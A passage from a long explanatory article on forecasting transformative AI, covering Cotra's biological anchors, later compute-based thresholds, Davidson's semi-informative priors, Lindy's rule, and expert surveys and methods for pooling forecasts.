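The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ operations per second by a billion seconds, about 32 years. The result, 10²⁴ operations, was only ten times the compute that DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because AI systems were using so much more experience than people do. She still gave this anchor little weight, arguing that if a transformative model took so little compute to train, some rich company would probably have trained one already.

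She applied the same reasoning to every anchor. She ruled out thresholds below AlphaStar's 10²³ operations and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and she accounted for the loss when setting the weights. This is a rough, informal version of the reweighting a forecaster would do after a trend passes part of a mixture.

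For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that each performed 10⁴ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. She thought engineers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, but she kept the figure unchanged because she might also have undercounted.

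The genome anchor sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million, on the theory that evolution searched for compact instructions for building a brain rather than over brains directly. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She kept the anchor mostly as a guess at how much of a model's training has to involve long examples.

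The lowest and highest medians differ by a factor of 10¹³, or about 43 doublings. The median of the mixture is near 10³⁵, and about 15% of the probability is above 10⁴¹. Cotra presented the weights as judgments. She thought, for example, that someone could reasonably put the chance of needing more compute than the evolution anchor at 25% instead of 10%, but she could not see how to defend 50%.

### From operations to a date

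The second half of the method is an ordinary extrapolation from assumptions that Epoch AI lists in its summary of the report. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by about a factor of a million. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

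A hand calculation nearly reproduces the central forecast. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion. If a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and by 2025 the price halves twice and algorithmic efficiency doubles twice, that budget would buy the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms. A threshold of 10³⁵ is then 26 doublings away. Rising spending, falling hardware prices and better algorithms together provide 1.3 doublings a year until spending reaches its cap in about 2041, and a little over 0.8 a year after that, so the threshold is crossed in about 2047.

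The full calculation gave a median of 2052, with an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The 10th percentile was 2031. The 90th was beyond 2100, largely because Cotra assumed that a threshold above the evolution anchor would not be crossed this century. She rounded her own median to 2050. (A forecasting tournament in 2022 asked its participants to predict several of the same inputs.)

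*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and the chance by 2036 to 35%. She had come to think that short training examples were more likely to be enough, and she had a lower threshold in mind, AI that could automate AI research. The first change alone could account for most of the shift, because the short-horizon median is 11.6 doublings below the medium-horizon one, which is nine years at 1.3 doublings a year. In a published discussion in 2023, she gave a median of 13 years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, which suggests a date around 2036, though that milestone isn't quite the same.

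### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He mainly argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but this doesn't imply that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky saw no better reason to trust a forecast based on comparing the number of operations they perform.

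Yudkowsky also pointed to earlier attempts, such as one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to allow human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed ahead of time, but human-level AI did not follow by 2010. Yudkowsky thought this was because nobody knew enough about how to build a mind. He argued that enough of that knowledge could reduce the compute required to far below any biological figure, while with too little of it no affordable amount would be enough. A smooth curve for algorithmic efficiency cannot represent the discovery of a different method. He thought AI would probably arrive well before 2050.

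Cotra's report contains some evidence that natural and artificial designs are comparable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised her, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If AI resembles other technologies, the brain's computation indicates how much AI needs to within a few factors of ten. But Yudkowsky's objection is about a machine that nobody yet knew how to build, and the comparison covered only existing inventions.

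Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He largely agreed that the method could not identify the year, but he valued it for setting a rough latest date. If training one enormous model by known methods would work and becomes affordable by some year, then transformative AI should arrive by about that year, or earlier if someone finds a cheaper way. This counts against confidence that transformative AI will not happen this century, which was a common view at the time.

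That bound holds only if no other shortage or regulation delays the training run and the chosen anchor is high enough. Cotra was about 80% sure that the amount of compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and 90% sure of the evolution anchor. Her dates also depend on prices continuing to fall and budgets continuing to grow for decades. Even if the bound holds, the threshold could be crossed earlier. Anyone who planned around 2050 as the expected date would have been relying on the part of the forecast that Karnofsky did not defend.

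Events since 2021 have tested the central date more than the bound, which can't be proved wrong until its date has passed. The central date looks late, mostly because of the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed. She drew on a study that found image-recognition algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in about six years, which is more than five doublings, but she assumed only about half that pace. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If the hand calculation above uses that rate from 2020 onwards and keeps the 10³⁵ threshold and every other input unchanged, the crossing moves from 2047 to 2033.

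Yudkowsky was therefore right that the method understated the effect of new ideas. But he had expected brute-force scaling to matter less than it did. The systems that now carry out research tasks came from the path Cotra described, in which companies trained very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and for years the networks' abilities rose predictably with compute.

The anchors themselves are harder to judge. Suppose a leading model of late 2026 took 10²⁶ operations to train. That is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations on Cotra's scale if algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, or 5 × 10³⁰ if the gain was sixfold a year. Either way, the model would be past the lifetime anchor's median and approaching the short-horizon anchor's. Transformative AI within the next few years would then seem to support the short-horizon anchor, but only weakly, because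 the six medians are spread so evenly that any threshold between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ is within a factor of 60 of one of them.

### Later thresholds measured in compute

In *The Direct Approach*, Epoch AI's Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to derive a threshold without using biology. They started from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a language model's prediction error, or *loss*, falls with more compute. Some loss always remains because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest measures how far the model's text differs statistically from human text. When this difference is small enough, even a careful judge would have to read a very long passage to tell the two apart. They reasoned that a model whose output is indistinguishable from human work over the length of a scientific paper could do the work of writing such papers.

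If the removable loss is d, measured in natural-log units per token (a token is a word or part of one), each token gives an ideal judge d units of evidence on average. Reaching odds of r to 1 therefore takes about

ln(r)/d

tokens. A human judge is less efficient and needs some multiple of this, the *slowdown factor*.

In the scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022, removable loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so making the indistinguishable passage ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much compute. Chinchilla took 6 × 10²³ operations to train and had a removable loss of about 0.25, which means an ideal judge needs about 9 tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1. Matching human text over 10,000 tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10³² operations with a slowdown factor of 50, or 10³⁷ with a factor of 10.

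The estimate avoids guesses about worms and synapses, but a fivefold uncertainty about how well people spot machine-written text becomes a 35,000-fold uncertainty about the threshold. Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, since a model could do a scientist's job without imitating every quirk of how scientists write. The bound may not hold, because experiments and the judgment behind them leave only traces in the finished paper. Epoch's interactive version, which added trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, gave a median date in the early 2030s.

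Other models kept a biological threshold but changed how AI progresses towards it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, uses a central estimate of about 10³⁶ operations for AI that could do all cognitive tasks, assuming the algorithms of the early 2020s. It puts the requirement for AI that could do 20% of those tasks about 10,000 times lower. In the model, progress between the two levels speeds up as AI takes over research and investors spend more.

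At the 1.3 doublings a year in Cotra's inputs, four factors of ten would take about ten years, while Davidson's central estimate was about three. His median for full automation was in the early 2040s, roughly a decade before Cotra's, even though his threshold was no lower than hers. In a model like Davidson's, moving the threshold by a factor of ten changes the date less than it would on a straight trend, because progress is faster by the time the threshold is near.

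Epoch's GATE, which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a model of the whole economy that includes a similar threshold. Automation rises with effective compute, and output rises with automation. Investors choose how much to put into chips, chip factories and algorithms, knowing what automation will earn them. In the model's standard runs, they invest far more than companies were investing in 2025, so full automation comes sooner. Users can set the threshold, and Epoch offers GATE more as a way to explore scenarios than as a forecast.

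Across these models, the forecast dates moved one or two decades earlier, while the estimated thresholds stayed in the same broad range. Faster algorithmic progress, higher spending and help from AI itself account for the earlier dates. No one had found evidence that located the threshold more precisely.

### Training compute as a scale in 2026

All of these forecasts assume that training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, tracks what AI can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, by Anthropic's chief science officer, contains data that bear on this assumption. Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies limit their AI development based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve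 problems and act as an assistant.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress, which he called the main source of recent gains in capability.

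Outsiders had been overestimating training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of it, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In a reply to backslashN, he halved his estimate of the hardware time involved. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Outsiders therefore know today's level on this scale only to within a factor of several, although they can test what the same models can do.

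Kaplan went further, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research. If so, AI could reach the milestone while raw compute stayed flat, and a forecaster watching only compute would see no change beforehand. Lawmakers have a related problem, because California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations to define the models covered by their AI safety laws. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

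Effective compute is supposed to solve this, but there is no fixed rate for converting better algorithms into extra operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by 4 at 10²⁵. Davidson thinks this matters little for companies that measure their progress every few months. It matters more for a threshold of 10³⁵ operations "with 2020 algorithms", because nobody has run 2020 algorithms at anything near that size, and small runs don't establish how many extra operations a better algorithm would be worth there.

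Reinforcement learning makes the conversion harder still. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, according to 机器之心. Their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks, were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, because OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to reason through problems. Loss alone, which the Direct Approach uses to derive its threshold, would rank these two models in the wrong order. This is consistent with the derived threshold being an upper bound, but it may be far above the true threshold.

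The relation between loss and capability has also changed over time. Radar Digital reports that METR found OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in the preceding years, with no comparable acceleration in measures of capability. In the earlier period, capability had accelerated more than loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, whose gains come largely from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss does not measure.

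Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Most of that compute is not included in the operation count of a single training run. In the notation of the previous section, compute remains a good guide to b, the speed of the trend, but the size of the largest training run has become a poor measure of x, and so a poor scale for locating θ.

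## Tom Davidson's prior from the history of AI research

A forecaster who distrusts every capability scale can try to do without one. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field at Dartmouth. Each year this person learns how much labor and computing power the field has used, and that it has not yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. He meant the answer as a starting point that forecasters could adjust for what they knew about actual AI systems.

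### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His method treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. In the AI version, each year of research is a trial with an unknown chance p of producing AGI, and someone who has no idea what p is starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

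The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures, the density for p is therefore

(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ,

where the factor n + 1 makes the total probability 1. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this density:

∫₀¹ p(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

By 2020 the field had failed to produce AGI for 64 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves 65/81, or 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 20% under this rule.

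Davidson didn't believe this figure, because the same prior gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. It also has the strange result that someone who in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace, would have been 94% sure by 2020 that it is impossible.

The rule also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. With months as trials, the chance of AGI within ten years of 1956 rises from 91% to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed this dependence. In their version, if an event has not happened in T years, the chance that it stays away for another t years is

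1/(1 + t/T) = T/(T + t).

For 64 and 16 years this is again 80%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is as over-optimistic as Laplace's when there is reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson's remedy was to let the forecaster choose the chance that the first trial succeeds. Call this *first-trial probability* 1/N. The forecaster also chooses a number of *virtual successes*, v, which sets how firmly they hold to 1/N as failures accumulate. It is as if they had seen v successes in vN imaginary trials before the real ones began. After n real failures, the record is v successes in vN + n trials, so the chance for the next trial is

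v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

(Formally, the uniform prior on p becomes a beta distribution.) Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson preferred a v between 0.5 and 1, after comparing how fast a forecaster would update under different values. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a century of failure isn't very surprising, yet it would cut the yearly chance to 1/1,100 with v at 0.1. The yearly chance would fall to 1/200 with v at 1, and only to 1/110 with v at 10.

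When v is 1, the products cancel as before, and the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which makes the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. The 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020 lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the forecast is low almost entirely because the starting chance was low. The prior also has a heavy tail. Each failed year adds a year to the median remaining wait, which grew from 299 years in 1956 to 363 in 2020.

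To choose N, Davidson looked at how often comparable events happen. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. To allow for the failures missing from that list, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives 1/300. Perhaps two technological changes in history were as large as AGI would be, which suggests a yearly chance below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were working on about ten technologies that could transform society, and he expected fewer than one success every two decades, so the yearly chance for each should be below 1/100. Notable mathematical conjectures had been proved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

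### Counting effort instead of years

A year when thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because a fixed amount of extra research tends to achieve less as a field grows.

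With this definition, a field that grows at a constant rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. Davidson assumed that his first-trial probability was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. AI research had been growing at about 11%, so each calendar year counted as about 2.5 trials. The 64 years before 2020 become 160 trials and the next 16 years become 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

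The chance doubles rather than rising 2.5-fold because faster growth also means more past failures. However high the first-trial probability is, the chance can exceed 20% only if growth speeds up. At a constant growth rate, the 16 years after 2020 contain a fifth of all the trials between 1956 and 2036.

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run, and growth in compute was speeding up. The largest run grew by nearly 18 factors of ten from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 to GPT-3 in 2020. He expected it to grow by another 3.3 factors of ten by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, or 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. The ceiling on the probability by 2036 is 16% in the first case and 26% in the second. To turn these ceilings into estimates, he had to guess how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. His main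 guess, that five doublings of compute equal one doubling of total research effort, gave estimates of 7% and 13%.

His overall figure for compute was higher because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting failures late. One starts when a training run first used more computation than a brain performs in two weeks, about 10²¹ operations. The reasoning is that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to fix its faults. GPT-3's training used only 300 times that much computation, so there had been few failures to count.

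| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

*Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.*

For his final estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial a starting weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%. He then reweighted them by how well each had predicted the lack of AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

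### Objections and replies

The estimates depend heavily on the first-trial probability, and Davidson called his arguments for it "fairly weak". Raising it from 1/3,000 to 1/50, the lowest and highest values he thought anyone could easily defend, raises the calendar-year estimate from 0.5% to 12%. He replied that several weak comparisons are still better than a prior chosen for its mathematical simplicity, like the one in Laplace's rule, which gives even odds in the first year. That seems right, but the first-trial probability, the main number in the forecast, is still close to a guess.

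The starting date has a fairly small effect on the estimate. With N at 300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the calendar-year estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate work since then, would lower it to 0.2%, but Davidson answered that an ancient year saw far less technological progress than a modern one. If each year counts in proportion to its progress, the years before 1956 add only about 139 trials, and the estimate is 3.1%. The date matters more when the first-trial probability is high and trials are frequent. In the highest compute case, a late start raises the estimate from 22% to 28%.

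A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, objected that research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability is evidence about later ones. Davidson had anticipated something like this objection. He regarded the trials as a convenient way to produce a distribution over the total effort AGI requires, and he argued that other reasonable distributions, given the same views about difficulty, would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

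He tested this with a model in which AGI requires many separate achievements. Keeping the chance of AGI within a century at 25%, he found that requiring 100 achievements instead of one raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%, because success became less likely in the early years and therefore more likely later. But the model includes no assumption about how many achievements are still missing. If we knew that three independent achievements were missing after 64 years of work, even Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance by 2036, and all three together only 0.8%. Knowing how many achievements are missing can therefore change the estimate 25-fold, far more than the choice of distribution does.

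Davidson left out such facts on purpose. In 2021 he thought that omitting them made his near-term figures too high, because AI was clearly not about to match people at everything. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should count those years as failures too, which lowers his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

Those years have now passed without AGI in his sense. Under the prior, AGI by 2036 is now much less likely, even though AI went from GPT-3 to systems that carry out research tasks lasting days in the same period. Updating the prior's inputs would offset some of this drop. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, is already 2.5 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's, and Davidson's cautious case allowed for an increase of 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036. Still, a person in isolation would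 have missed most of the evidence that led other forecasters to expect AGI sooner, so nobody in 2026 has a good reason to forecast as that person would.

The method remains a good answer to the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried and failed for so long. Davidson found that the failures alone could not justify a probability much below 5% that AGI would arrive by 2036. To go lower, a forecaster needs other evidence, or must have believed before any research began that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Forecasters can also use the method for milestones that have no measured trend, where the alternative is often a number with no stated reasoning.

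### Lindy's rule

Forecasters apply a similar argument to trends. *Lindy's rule* is that things which don't wear out, such as technologies, can be expected to last in proportion to how long they have lasted already. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns signs of alien technology, states it as

E[X − L | X ≥ L] = aL,

where X is the total lifetime, L the present age and a a constant. Let S(L) be the chance of lasting beyond age L. The expected remaining life is the area under S beyond L, divided by S(L). Setting this equal to aL, multiplying by S(L) and differentiating gives −S = aS + aLS′, so S must fall in proportion to

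1/L^(1 + 1/a).

If a is 1, a trend that has lasted T years has a (T/(T + t))² chance of lasting another t years. A more common version sets the *median* remaining life equal to the present age, which gives a chance of T/(T + t). This is Sevilla and Erdil's formula, with the end of the trend as the event that has not happened yet.

Scott Alexander used it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), which argues against assuming that AI progress is about to level off. He dated the current era of scaling from 2019, so by default he expected it to last another seven years, with a 22% chance (2/9) that the trend would change within two. He called the seven years an average, but the 22% comes from treating them as the median. With an average of seven years, the chance would be 40%. His examples include a Wharton team that fitted flattening curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026. The next model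 landed well above their forecast.

The same formula limits how far anyone should extrapolate. At METR's pace, a threshold 10 doublings away takes 3.6 years to reach, and a seven-year-old trend has a 66% chance of lasting that long. For a threshold 30 doublings away, the chance is 40%. A trend can also end by speeding up, so the remaining probability isn't all probability of delay. The starting date hardly affected Davidson's estimate, but it matters a great deal here. METR's current pace goes back only to 2023, and treating the trend as three years old lowers the two figures to about 45% and 22%.

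Davidson distrusted this kind of reasoning. People expect a month-old building to stand for more than another month, because most buildings do. He thought the rule was roughly valid only for things that have already lasted much longer than anyone first expected.

It can also err in the other direction. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used a closely related rule to predict, with 95% confidence, that the journal *Nature* would last another 3.15 to 4,800 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that anyone could be right with such a wide interval, and that the rule should be judged by the high probability it gives to very long lifetimes. For example, the rule gave Gott, who was 46 at the time, a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

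For AI, the median version gives a seven-year-old trend a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years. At METR's pace, that is about 176 doublings, which would take the time horizon from 12 hours to many times the age of the universe. Alexander recommends the rule only to people who know nothing about what drives a trend. A forecaster who knows roughly how much money and electricity the world can spend on AI should give the trend a much lower chance of lasting that long.

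## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A forecaster can ask people who know the field instead of choosing a formula. Surveys and tournaments usually ask when a milestone will happen, or how likely it is by a given year. Each answer depends on where the respondent thinks the threshold is and how fast they expect AI to approach it, but respondents rarely state either.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

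Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the best-known survey in October 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted about 18,500 researchers who had published the year before in six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague about the topic, so as not to attract mainly people with strong views on it. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded.

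Of these people, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A group of 774 answered a question about the *full automation of labor*, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

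In an April 2026 review for the research organization RAND, Sarma and colleagues say the second milestone also requires the economy to deploy the machines. The survey's wording rules this out, because respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

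### Thresholds hidden in the answers

The survey assigned questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views about AI. If they also assumed the same trend, the difference between their forecasts must come from where they placed the threshold. Cotra's inputs have effective compute doubling 1.3 times a year. At that rate, waits of 24 and 93 years put the thresholds about 31 and 121 doublings away. The second threshold would then require about 10²⁷ times as much effective compute as the first, which is implausible for two such similar milestones. More likely, many respondents had no particular threshold in mind until they read the question and had to imagine one.

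AI can do every task only once it can do the hardest one, but people who read "every task" may think of typical tasks. The people who forecast full automation first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues say this exercise may have contributed to the gap between the two sets of forecasts. They also suggest that respondents associated occupations with physical work, or thought about adoption despite the instructions. Physical work can't be the whole explanation, since the "last" occupations named most often were in computing and mathematics.

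The answers also depended on the format of the question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point came after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 in the second's. Both groups were asked about the same milestone, so for any given rate of progress, the change of format alone doubled the implied distance to it. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate and weighted them equally.

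*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent who answered in years put a 50% chance of full automation 70 years away, while the median respondent who answered in probabilities saw only a 10% chance within 50 years.

One question came close to asking about the threshold directly. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If the area covered a fraction f of the distance in y years and keeps the same pace, the remaining wait is

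y(1 − f)/f.

In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a median wait of 19 years until human-level performance in a single research area. A researcher with five years in an area would get roughly this answer by assuming that it had come a fifth of the way in that time and would continue at the same rate. The result is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for all tasks and far from the 93 they gave for all occupations. But it only weakly supports the 24-year forecast, because human-level performance in one research area is an easier milestone than either.

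The earlier date is also the one most readers have seen. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

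The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. A single forecaster with these numbers would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of the 80% chance for the century) and would reach even odds only in the later 2050s. The date also includes any delay before the panelists recognize that AI has crossed the threshold.

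In another question, the institute specified the threshold and asked the panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate when the survey opened, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away, or about ten months at the pace METR measured. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups therefore expected the trend to slow a great deal, and their late dates for AGI may reflect that expectation as much as a belief that the threshold is distant.

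Other groups expect human-level AI sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a public survey on AI in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and compute-based models had central estimates in the 2030s. They say compute trends have predictive value because they follow from hardware economics and investment, but note that the influential models built on these trends lack independent validation. Surveys draw on many people's knowledge, but question wording alone can shift their dates by a decade or more.

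Forecasts from all these methods have moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues find this agreement somewhat reassuring. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters all see the same new AI systems and can read each other's forecasts.

### Combining the answers

To combine forecasts, analysts usually first turn each person's answers into a full probability distribution. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three answers. Such a curve generally can't match all three exactly. One respondent whose answers Adamczewski examined had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

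The rule for combining the curves matters much more. Suppose two experts have normal distributions for the distance to a threshold, each with a standard deviation of 3 doublings. The near expert's mean is 6 doublings and the far expert's is 14. Averaging their probabilities, as Grace and colleagues did, gives an equal-weight mixture of their densities, f₁ and f₂.

*Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the densities instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

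f ∝ √(f₁f₂).

| Pooling rule | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance of a threshold within 3 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10 | 5 | 3.5 to 16.5 | 8% |
| Pool logarithmically | 10 | 3 | 6.2 to 13.8 | 1% |

*Two experts combined with equal weights. Distances are in doublings.*

Averaging the two experts' forecasts gives the same mean as logarithmic pooling, but an interval 1.7 times as wide and eight times the chance of a crossing within about 13 months at METR's pace. Averaging is appropriate when one expert is probably right and nobody knows which, while logarithmic pooling is appropriate when both are partly right and their errors tend to cancel. Here the logarithmic pool gives the highest probability to a distance of 10 doublings, which each expert considers less than half as likely as their own best guess. Averaging is safer for a planner worried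 about an early crossing, because the combined forecast still reflects a serious warning from only one expert.

On a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds. In Adamczewski's example, two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the logarithmic average is 3.2%. If the first expert lowers their answer to 0.1%, the ordinary average hardly changes, at 5.05%, while the logarithmic average falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this rule on the survey because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can force the pooled answer to zero. He used the median probability for each year, though he had little confidence that it was better than the average. The median gives a narrower forecast than the average because it ignores how far the extreme answers are from the rest.

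None of these rules considers who has forecast well before. Risk analysts often use a method by the mathematician Roger Cooke that does. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for perhaps ten quantities whose true values the analyst knows. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The method compares the actual shares sᵢ with these expected shares pᵢ by calculating

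2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions. The expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Multiplying it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are gives the expert's weight, and anyone whose calibration is below a minimum gets no weight. The analyst then averages the probabilities with these weights.

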